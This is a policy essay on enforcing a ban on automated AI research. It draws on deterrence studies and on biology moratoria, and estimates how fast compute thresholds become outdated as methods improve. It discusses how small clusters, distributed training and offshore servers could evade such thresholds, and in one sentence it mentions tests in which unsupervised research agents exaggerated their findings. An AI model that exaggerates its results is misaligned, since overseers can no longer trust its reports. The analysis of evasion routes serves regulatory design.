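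Progress might slow by less than research effort does. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that quadrupling computing doubles the pace of progress. If the same were true of all research effort, cutting effort to 10% of its former level would leave progress at about 32% of its former pace, and cutting it to 1% would leave 10%. A year's worth of progress would then take about three years in the first case and ten in the second.

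### Certainty and severity

The certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment", according to the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). It summarizes a 2013 review of the evidence on criminal deterrence by Daniel Nagin of Carnegie Mellon University.

Nagin's later review, *Deterrence*, describes several studies of long sentences. In California, people with two convictions for serious crimes faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of similar people with one such conviction, a moderate effect for so large a penalty. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida did not commit noticeably fewer crimes on turning 18, when they began to face adult courts. By contrast, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail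 got many people to pay overdue fines. On this evidence, the 20-year maximum in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would not deter many more people than a two-year sentence would.

People's beliefs about their chances of being punished influence them more than the true odds do. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) likewise emphasises the perceived certainty of punishment. Apel's *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* reports that people know the legal penalties only imperfectly but notice changes in enforcement, especially for things they do themselves. A few well-publicised prosecutions might therefore frighten many AI researchers, who follow news about their field closely. The effect would fade if years went by without another case.

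Deterrence is weakest for secret experiments on a private server. The ban would put more pressure on an ambitious academic, who has to publish to get credit, than on someone who works for private satisfaction.

Most of this research concerns theft, violence and similar crimes, and academics differ from the people in those studies. They have a lot of social and economic standing to lose, and Nagin notes that informal consequences, such as losing that standing or being censured by friends and family, may be far worse than the legal penalty and can follow from an arrest alone. For start-ups, the better comparison is corporate crime. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016) combined 58 studies and found that regulatory policy was the only measure that significantly deterred companies when used alone, and not in every type of study. Combinations of measures worked more consistently. To get start-ups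 to comply, a government would probably have to inspect some of them as well as threaten them with prosecution.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species and insert them into bacteria. Some feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape and spread a toxin or cancer-causing genes. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the committee asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" experiments with other animal genes.

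The committee that called for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments could not punish anyone, yet Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum calling for tighter limits. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". That seems right for Western universities, but the Soviet Union had just started a secret biological weapons programme, and its scientists continued such experiments.

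The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments was easier to comply with because it was narrow and short. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume work under safeguards. James Watson, who had helped write the 1974 appeal for the moratorium, was already demanding that it end. A ban on automated AI research would probably last for years, and many researchers would oppose it from the start.

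The first known American violations came after the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. The NIH funded the vast majority of this research and could withdraw its money. A University of California team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a carrier molecule before the NIH had approved it. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that the scientists had admitted breaking the rules, and that others in the field were asking how they had finished so quickly. A Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments.

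Cook-Deegan examined this case and two others for a US bioethics commission in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*. In one, a matter of paperwork, the NIH withheld money from Charles Thomas, a Harvard scientist, because it had no safety agreement for his work. Thomas had filed the form with Harvard on 2 November 1977, but it did not reach the NIH until 9 December. By then the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had asked for information.

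The last case was much more serious. In the summer of 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) treated patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant genes, without permission from his university or the NIH. A newspaper exposed him that autumn. *GAB Decision 340*, the ruling on a later appeal, put the funding withheld at $162,283. Rivals, campaigners and journalists drew attention to these violations without needing an inspector's powers.

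### Cloned and gene-edited children

After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked privately funded scientists to hold off too. Many countries made it a crime to produce a cloned child. No one has ever shown that they produced one. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious sect, announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never allowed independent tests.

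Researchers may have obeyed bans on human cloning partly because cloning is difficult and few people want it. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades later, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. Anyone who tried this with people would need dozens of women willing to risk miscarriages. By contrast, each failed experiment by an AI research agent wastes a few minutes of computing time.

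Editing the genes of embryos is easier, and one researcher broke the prohibition on it. In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, produced twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting edited embryos but set no specific criminal penalty. A journalist found He's entry in a clinical trials registry and broke the story in November 2018. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against going ahead, but none had made the plans public. This suggests that colleagues may not report a secret AI project either.

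Chinese investigators said He Jiankui had forged his ethics approval. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan. It also convicted two colleagues. China later made implanting edited embryos a separate crime. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who talked openly in 2019 about editing embryos for pregnancies, did not go ahead without official approval. But commercial interest has revived. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and said it would not attempt a pregnancy until it had shown the method to be safe.

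### Dangerous virus experiments

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In January 2012, after two teams had made a bird flu virus that spread between ferrets, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to about a year, and no one is thought to have broken it. The group was small, its members knew one another, and they needed specialised laboratories.

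In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials began reviewing such experiments individually.

The main dispute was over which work the pause covered. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. The NIH decided that the pause didn't cover this work, on condition that EcoHealth report at once if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. EcoHealth disputed this. The NIH got the result from a progress report that arrived about two years late. The government suspended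 EcoHealth's funding in 2024 and then barred it from federal grants for five years.

Boston University exposed another gap in 2022, when its researchers combined parts of two coronavirus variants. NIH officials said they should have been told about the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself and so had no duty to tell them.

### How AI research differs

| Restricted work | Equipment and cost | Copying the result | Commercial reward |
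|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | An ordinary biology laboratory and scarce enzymes | Takes a laboratory and trained staff | Very large, beginning with insulin |
| Human cloning | A fertility clinic, donated eggs and many surrogates | Very difficult | Small |
| Embryo editing | A fertility clinic and cheap editing tools | Takes a clinic and willing parents | Potentially large |
| Gain-of-function research | A high-containment laboratory costing millions | Takes a similar laboratory | Small |
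| Automated AI research | One chip to a few dozen, from about $24 a night | Instant and free for code and weights | Very large |

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the closest match, since the equipment was fairly ordinary and the rewards were enormous. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force. Scientists still held back until it ended, which suggests that even people who expect to profit will accept a short pause if respected colleagues ask for it. The 1,300 employees who signed July's letter on pacing AI development might have some of the same influence.

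The biggest difference from embryo editing is that a violation of an AI ban is much easier to copy. He Jiankui's violation affected three children, and another scientist who wanted to repeat it would have needed a clinic, embryos and willing parents. If one person breaks an AI ban and posts a better harness, thousands of others can use it the same day, so one release can undo everyone else's restraint. Encryption is a closer precedent. Bernstein and Junger asked for permission to publish their encryption code and then went to court, but Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet in 1991 despite the export rules.

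Biologists in 1974 also worried that they or their technicians might get infected, whereas a student using a research agent faces no comparable personal risk. The feared catastrophe would come later, from someone else's training run, and many researchers doubt it will happen at all.

### Pressure on universities

Universities are much easier to influence than individuals. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA came to apply to all such research at any institution that took NIH money for it, whoever paid for the experiment. A similar condition on AI grants would close the gap that Boston University found. University administrators could enforce it by suspending the cluster accounts of anyone who broke the rules. The threat would deter AI researchers less than it did biologists, because a group can pay for small AI experiments with a credit card.

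Ethics boards in their present form would be of little use, because in the United States they review research on human subjects, and research in which an agent tunes a language model involves none. Universities could set up something more like the biosafety committees that approve work with recombinant DNA. These would prevent many accidental violations, but they could do little about a researcher who lies, as He Jiankui did when he forged his ethics approval, and volunteers and hobbyists would never apply to one.

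Journals and conferences could refuse papers whose authors had used agents illegally. Students need publications to get jobs, so this would remove much of the reason to break the ban. Editors would mostly have to take authors at their word, though, and a rejected author could still post the method online. Journals turned down He Jiankui's paper on the gene-edited twins, but he had already announced the births on YouTube.

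Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, have recently tried to restrict submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that arXiv, the largest of them, would limit each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv's managers called the cap a stopgap while they improved their procedures. Submissions still rose by 4% in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

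Submissions could have risen even if every researcher obeyed the limit, since about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would be enough to produce October's total. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that co-authors can also take turns submitting, because the cap applies to whoever submits the paper. A ban that rationed experiments per person would have the same weakness. One month is also too short to judge the policy, and submissions might have risen faster without it.

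Rules about how authors did the work are harder to enforce than a numerical cap. 404 Media reported that in May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit obviously AI-generated papers. The headline of Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) gives one common reaction. Moderators can spot an invented reference or a chatbot's stray remark, but a competent paper looks the same whether a student or an agent ran the experiments. Moderators can judge a paper's subject more easily, and one social science preprint server has paused most new submissions about AI for 90 days. A permanent pause would keep out a great deal of legal research along with the illegal work.

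### One person with agents

These pressures work best on people who need collaborators. Suppose a serious project takes five specialists and 70 researchers worldwide are willing to break the ban, as the guess of 99.9% compliance would imply for conference attendees. They could form at most 14 teams, and probably far fewer, since they would have to find one another without approaching an informer or an undercover officer. If AI agents can do the work of the other four specialists, each of the 70 could run a project without recruiting anyone.

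Agents also change who can break the law. Today most people with the skill to improve a frontier model have well-paid jobs and reputations to lose, which gives them strong reasons to comply. An agent that supplied the skill would let people with much less to lose attempt the same research. The agent itself needs no salary or publications, and the threat of prison does not deter it.

Biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026), who opposes arXiv's cap, writes that someone using agents overnight can get from one question to the next in days instead of months. In her account, people still choose the questions and judge the results. This fits the tests in which unsupervised agents gave up too early or exaggerated their findings. So for now, a lone holdout needs to be a good researcher, though Scher expects that to change.

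He thinks enforcers have one advantage, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. A government could require cloud companies to watch what agents do without having their employees followed or interviewed. That would help with hosted models but not with an open-weight model on a private server.

### Moving abroad

Researchers who don't want to obey could also leave the country. Cline did his experiments abroad after failing to get approval at home, but he kept his job at UCLA, so American officials could still punish him. Someone who emigrated for good would be harder to punish. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, acknowledges that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of them could greatly strengthen a programme in a country outside the agreement.

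The team says the treaty's ban on assisting forbidden research would apply to member countries' citizens and companies wherever they are, so researchers who emigrated to continue it would risk arrest. Governments would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to countries outside the treaty, and would pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to recruit. These measures suit well-known experts from large companies, but officials would have no reason to watch a student who had never worked at one. The student would not even need to travel, because anyone can rent a foreign server over the internet.

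The proposal relies mainly on controlling chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. If those countries and China joined the coalition, they could deny new chips to everyone else, and the chips already outside it would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also get access to shared computing clusters. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions and, if they moved towards superintelligence, cyberattacks or the seizure of their hardware.

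This is a convincing answer to the fear that a small country could host a frontier training run, but it is much weaker against small experiments. A country needs no new chips to let a few dozen foreigners use servers it already has, and bombing or hacking a university over an eight-chip experiment would be absurd. Whatever those researchers published would also be available in every member country within minutes.

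The MIRI team concedes that research outside the coalition could reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous system, but expects that a state with little computing power would need many years to offset the coalition's advantage, depending on how much research continues. Scher and colleagues expect research at today's pace to reduce the computing needed threefold each year. If research outside the coalition continued at a tenth of that pace, the same reduction would take ten years, and at a third of the pace it would take three.

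## Rules for large developers only: how long they would hold and what they would cost

A government that doubts it can police eight-chip servers could ban automated AI research only at large developers, on the grounds that nobody else has enough chips to train a frontier model. This rule would be far easier to enforce than a general ban and would leave most researchers alone. But it would get weaker every year, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. Depending on how fast methods improve, a small cluster might be enough to train one in under two years or in more than five.

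### The case for leaving small actors out

Most of the world's AI chips belong to big companies. Epoch AI has traced 78% of frontier chips to the companies that own them, and small actors' chips would be somewhere in the other 22%. Across about 500 large clusters studied in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), companies owned 80% of the computing power, up from 40% in 2019. The United States had about 75% of the computing power and China had 15%. The US and Chinese governments could therefore reach most frontier training, whereas a ban on eight-chip experiments would need help from nearly every country with a university.

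An exemption would also protect outsiders who check the companies' claims. Independent tests of research agents, such as those by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, cost only thousands of dollars per agent. If a ban stopped such tests, lawmakers would have to rely on figures the companies publish about themselves.

Compliance costs are another reason to limit the rules to large developers, since a ban on everyone might help the companies it was meant to restrain. Renting eight H100s for a year at $3 per chip-hour costs about $210,000. If the law required a start-up to hire a compliance officer for a similar sum, the cost of its research would double, while the same expense would be negligible for OpenAI.

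IFP offers five criteria for judging near-term measures on automated AI research. A measure should:

- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

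IFP wrote these criteria for preparatory steps such as transparency rules, and it does not propose a ban. If they are applied to a ban, the first two favour exempting small actors, since a student's overnight experiment is unlikely to cause irreversible harm by itself. The fourth is harder to satisfy, because a cautious company just above the size limit would have to stop while a reckless one just below it could carry on. IFP also fears that if AI causes serious disruption, politicians under pressure will adopt broad and badly reasoned measures, and it gives the proposed ban on new data centres as an example. That ban would slow research, but it would also deny people computing power they could use to make AI safer.

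### How exempt research gets back to large developers

If the student's agent finds a better training method and the student publishes it, staff at a large developer could test the method by hand and use it in the company's next model. A rule that only forbids large developers from automating their own research would not stop them. The law would also have to control what goes into large training runs, as MIRI's treaty would with its list of approved techniques.

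One student's discovery probably matters little, but there could be many students. A thousand exempt groups using Karpathy's autoresearch would together run about 100,000 experiments a night. Most would duplicate one another or find nothing, but the large developers would still get any useful results for free.

Large developers could also pay others to do the research. A company might fund a university laboratory to run research agents, or help former employees found a start-up with 30 chips, and then license the results. Lawmakers could limit this by treating research as the company's own if the company funds it, directs it or supplies the chips, much as California's SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. That would cover research done under contract, but probably not an unconditional gift to a university whose staff share the company's interests.

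Outsourcing has drawbacks for the company too. Thirty partners with 32 chips each would have 960 chips in total, but none could run an experiment that needs more than 32 at once. The company would also have to trust thirty outside groups with its plans. Outsourcing might be tolerable for tuning existing methods but poor for testing whether a new design works in a frontier model.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, because compute thresholds become outdated.

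### How long a threshold lasts

MIRI's treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40% of top speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds). If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is about two months' work for a company with 50,000 H100s, then a year's work on 16 H100s falls short by a factor of 500.

If better methods divide the requirement by *r* every year, the requirement after *t* years will be 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ FLOP. The cluster will meet it when *r*ᵗ reaches 500, so *t* = log 500 ÷ log *r*. The table shows the results for several rates. The last column shows the same calculation for the treaty's ceiling on training runs in monitored data centres, 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only 100 times too small.

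| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The middle column gives the date when a year-long run could start, so the model would appear up to a year later. The ceiling for monitored data centres would fail earlier, but inspectors would be on site to enforce a lower one.

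Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous capability needs, so the 10²⁶ figure is an assumption, but the deadline depends far more on the rate of progress than on where the threshold starts. If the true figure is 10²⁷, the small cluster's deadline comes 2.1 years later at the 3-fold rate, one year later at the 10-fold rate and about seven months later at the 60-fold rate. Changing the number of chips makes even less difference. A government that allowed only eight unmonitored chips instead of 16 would gain about seven and a half months at the slowest rate in the table and two months at the fastest.

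### Why the estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold

Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ so much partly because the researchers measured different things.

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho and his co-authors estimated how each model's accuracy related to its size, training text and release date. The study covers only pretraining and leaves out post-training, which has since made models much better at reasoning and programming.

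The highest estimate comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he plotted the least training compute used to reach it so far and measured how fast that minimum fell. The weighted average was 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60, and the median was 16-fold. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year.

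Scher calls this catch-up progress, meaning how soon developers can reach an existing capability with less computing power. They have an advantage over whoever reached it first because they can train on data generated by the first model and they know the capability is possible.

Each slope in his analysis depends on very few models, which is an obvious weakness of the method. Slopes for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on the post suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high average. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted this but still thought the method exaggerates progress, because developers of newer models are more likely to have trained them with the benchmarks in mind. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance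 that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Other estimates fall in between. Ho and others, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), combined many tests into a single scale of ability. Their main method gave 6-fold a year, and two alternatives gave 10-fold and 20-fold. In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho estimated about 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, and acknowledged that his answer might be somewhat arbitrary.

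The rate that applies to a ban depends on whether anyone has already built the dangerous model. If a large developer has built one and sells access to it, small groups can train their own models on its answers, so something like the catch-up rate applies. If the ban has kept everyone from building one, small groups have nothing that capable to copy, and the 60-fold figure probably overstates how fast they would close the gap.

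### If large developers stopped contributing

Nearly all these estimates cover a period when people did most of the research, so they are a rough guide to what would happen if a ban stopped large developers from automating research but let their staff continue by hand. Without a ban, the requirement would probably fall faster. If the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic applied to better methods everywhere, every figure in the table would halve.

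OpenAI's data also suggest that progress is speeding up inside large developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's own code. The models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Error also falls when a company trains with more computing power, so this measure doesn't isolate the effect of better methods.

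A stricter law might also stop large developers from training bigger models. Progress would then slow because the savings from scale-dependent methods would stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to these methods.

Two calculations suggest how slow progress might then be. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho calculates that the experiments by Gundlach's team imply a 2.23-fold improvement a year for models trained with about 10²³ FLOP, close to what 16 H100s can do in a year. At that rate, the 500-fold gap would take 7.7 years to close. Patel and Han measured gains of 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from training recipes, which multiply to 44-fold over six years. At that rate, about 1.9-fold a year, the gap would take almost ten years to close.

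Both calculations are probably too optimistic about the ban. They omit post-training, and the second rests on models trained with no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han also point out that much research on model design was meant to keep larger training runs stable and fit them into memory. If the size of training runs were limited, researchers would have little reason to work on these problems and might instead try to get more from small models.

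In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson doubts that freezing the size of training runs would slow large companies much. He suspects that they measure progress every few months, too short a time for training runs to grow much, so most of the progress they report would have happened at a constant scale. He is less sure in *Updates from METR report* (2026), where he writes that progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow. But he takes the fact that METR did not foresee any bottleneck as evidence against this.

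Small groups also would not lose everything that large developers discover, because large developers already keep some of it private. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic stopped research, a university group would miss its models more than its papers. It would hurt more if DeepSeek and Meta stopped publishing openly, since they produced seven of the eight most recent methods on Barnett's list from 2025.

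The slowdown could be large, but only if the law restricted much more than automated research. If progress fell to a third of its present pace, every period in the table would triple, and even at the 60-fold rate 16 H100s would need about four and a half years to catch up. A ban that let human researchers keep publishing, and let large developers test those researchers' findings, would lengthen these periods much less.

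### Training across many small clusters

The calculation above assumes that each small cluster works alone. Distributed training could let many of them work on one model.

In ordinary training, every chip starts a step with the same version of the model and processes a different portion of the text. The chips then combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. They do this so often that they need very fast links. According to *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), connections in data centres can carry more than 400 gigabits a second, while those in decentralised projects carry less than 10.

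DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the need for communication between groups of chips, which *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) describes as "islands". Each island trains its own copy of the model on its own text for many steps. The islands then exchange their changes, combine them and continue from a common version. They might do this every 100 steps instead of every step.

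Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish two uses of distributed training in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). In the first, a large company trains a model across several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Authorities would find it hard to miss either arrangement. In the second use, volunteers train a model together over the internet, which could weaken an exemption for small actors.

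Public agencies also use distributed training. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) reports that three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, jointly further trained Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion weights, splitting a collection of scientific papers equally among their sites. The same arrangement lets each laboratory keep its restricted data on site, so a ban on all research into distributed training would affect work unrelated to evading a threshold.

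Volunteer projects started small but have grown quickly. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a community that used consumer hardware to finish a training run in 22 days that would have taken eight V100s over three months. A public run in 2025 trained a model with 7.5 billion weights. In 2026 the Covenant project trained one with 72 billion weights over the internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

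By the usual rule of thumb, the Covenant run took 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take more than two years to do that much computation. A company with 50,000 H100s does about 340 times as much as the Covenant run in 90 days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that internet-based runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, which would close a 340-fold gap in two years. It concludes that frontier training over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough chips for it this decade.

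To perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, a collective would need 500 clusters of 16 H100s even if it lost no time to communication. At 2025 prices, those 8,000 chips would cost about $250 million. The collective would also lose some time to communication. The simulations in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* show that distributing the training adds little to the computing required unless there are many clusters with limited memory and slow connections, as there would be in a collective of small groups. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of decentralised computing, calls the results so far promising, particularly for models of a few billion weights, but notes that the field still needs standard comparisons of the full cost with that of ordinary training.

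If better methods cut the computing needed 10-fold each year, the collective would need only 50 clusters after one year and five after two. At that rate, ten clusters that cooperated perfectly would reach the dangerous capability a year before any one of them could alone.

### Limits on memory and bandwidth

MIRI's treaty already counts chips as one cluster if they work together on a job, so a large distributed run would be illegal without approval. That rule is hard to enforce. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would work because a DiLoCo island has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per weight, 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory, could train a model with up to 80 billion weights. Covenant's model would just fit, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would be far too large. A memory limit helps less against methods that divide one model among several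 sites, as the 7.5-billion-weight run did.

If memory limits were not enough, Barnett would consider lowering the permitted cluster size, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, or giving the task to intelligence agencies. But smaller clusters are harder to track, and he concedes that competent adversaries might defeat the traffic checks. Monitoring everyone's internet connection to find a few AI projects would also be hard to justify in a free country.

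Another proposal would limit the connections between servers in data centres that are allowed to run models but not train them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested it on two servers with four chips in total. Training sent about 100,000 times as much data between the servers as inference did, so a limit could block large training runs and still let a company serve its customers. The approach still worked when they tried DiLoCo, a training method that reduced the total traffic about a hundredfold. They warn that the approach has several major drawbacks, and the main threat is that future training methods might need much less communication.

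This could be useful at cloud companies that rent chips to small actors, because inspectors could check the limits there, but it would not help with servers that people keep in their own offices.

### Three ways to write the rule

| | Exempt small actors | Cover everyone but enforce against the large | Lower the thresholds over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's overnight experiment | Legal | Illegal, but officials seldom prosecute | Legal at first |
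| Work for a large developer by a small partner | Legal unless the law forbids it separately | Illegal | Legal until the partner exceeds the threshold |
| Burden on enforcers | A few dozen companies | The same companies, plus flagrant violations elsewhere | Grows every year |
| Main danger | Better methods make small clusters dangerous | Officials choose whom to punish | The limit falls to single chips |

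An exemption for small actors suits a government that wants a pause of a few years, perhaps to negotiate a treaty or to see whether safety research catches up. The government would have more than five years at the 3-fold rate and about 18 months at the 60-fold rate. Scher and colleagues expect that just registering clusters of 16 chips would continue into the second year. A government that chose this design would have to start preparing replacement rules at once.

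A ban that covered everyone would stop large developers from using exempt partners to get around it. Universities would also write the ban into their rules, and cloud companies would write it into their contracts, even if they never expected the police to investigate them. If most academics obey the law anyway, the government would get much of the benefit without searching university departments.

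When thousands of people break a law and few are prosecuted, officials can pick their targets. They might choose a critic of the government, or whoever is easiest to convict. Safety groups would probably stop their work first, because their own papers would be evidence against them. Congress could reduce the harm by letting small groups register safety research for free and by replacing prison with modest fines for small violations. Research on deterrence suggests that lighter penalties would weaken the law only slightly, because the length of a sentence matters less than the chance of getting caught.

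Lowering the thresholds as they become outdated is practical only if the ban has already slowed research. To keep up with a 10-fold yearly fall in requirements, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to fewer than two after one year. At the 60-fold rate, it would have to drop to about a quarter of a chip. If the ban had slowed the fall to a factor of 1.3 a year, for example, regulators would need to halve the limit about every two and a half years, which owners of small clusters could plan for.

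Regulators would also have to know the rate, and experts disagree about it even for past years. Barnett warns that regulators may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, and recommends acting early. Early action would burden small actors well before anyone could show that their clusters were dangerous.

Some AI companies would rather set limits by what a model can do. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, the error a model makes when predicting text. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a person from METR who thought this much better than limiting computing alone, since a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently. A limit on loss would not become outdated as a compute threshold does, because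 it would apply equally to two models that predict text equally well, even if one had taken a hundredth of the computing to train.

Kaplan, at Anthropic, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect what a model then learns about solving scientific problems and writing code. Small actors pose a simpler problem, because officials can measure loss only for models they have access to. An anonymous collective would not hand over its model for testing, though a university might.
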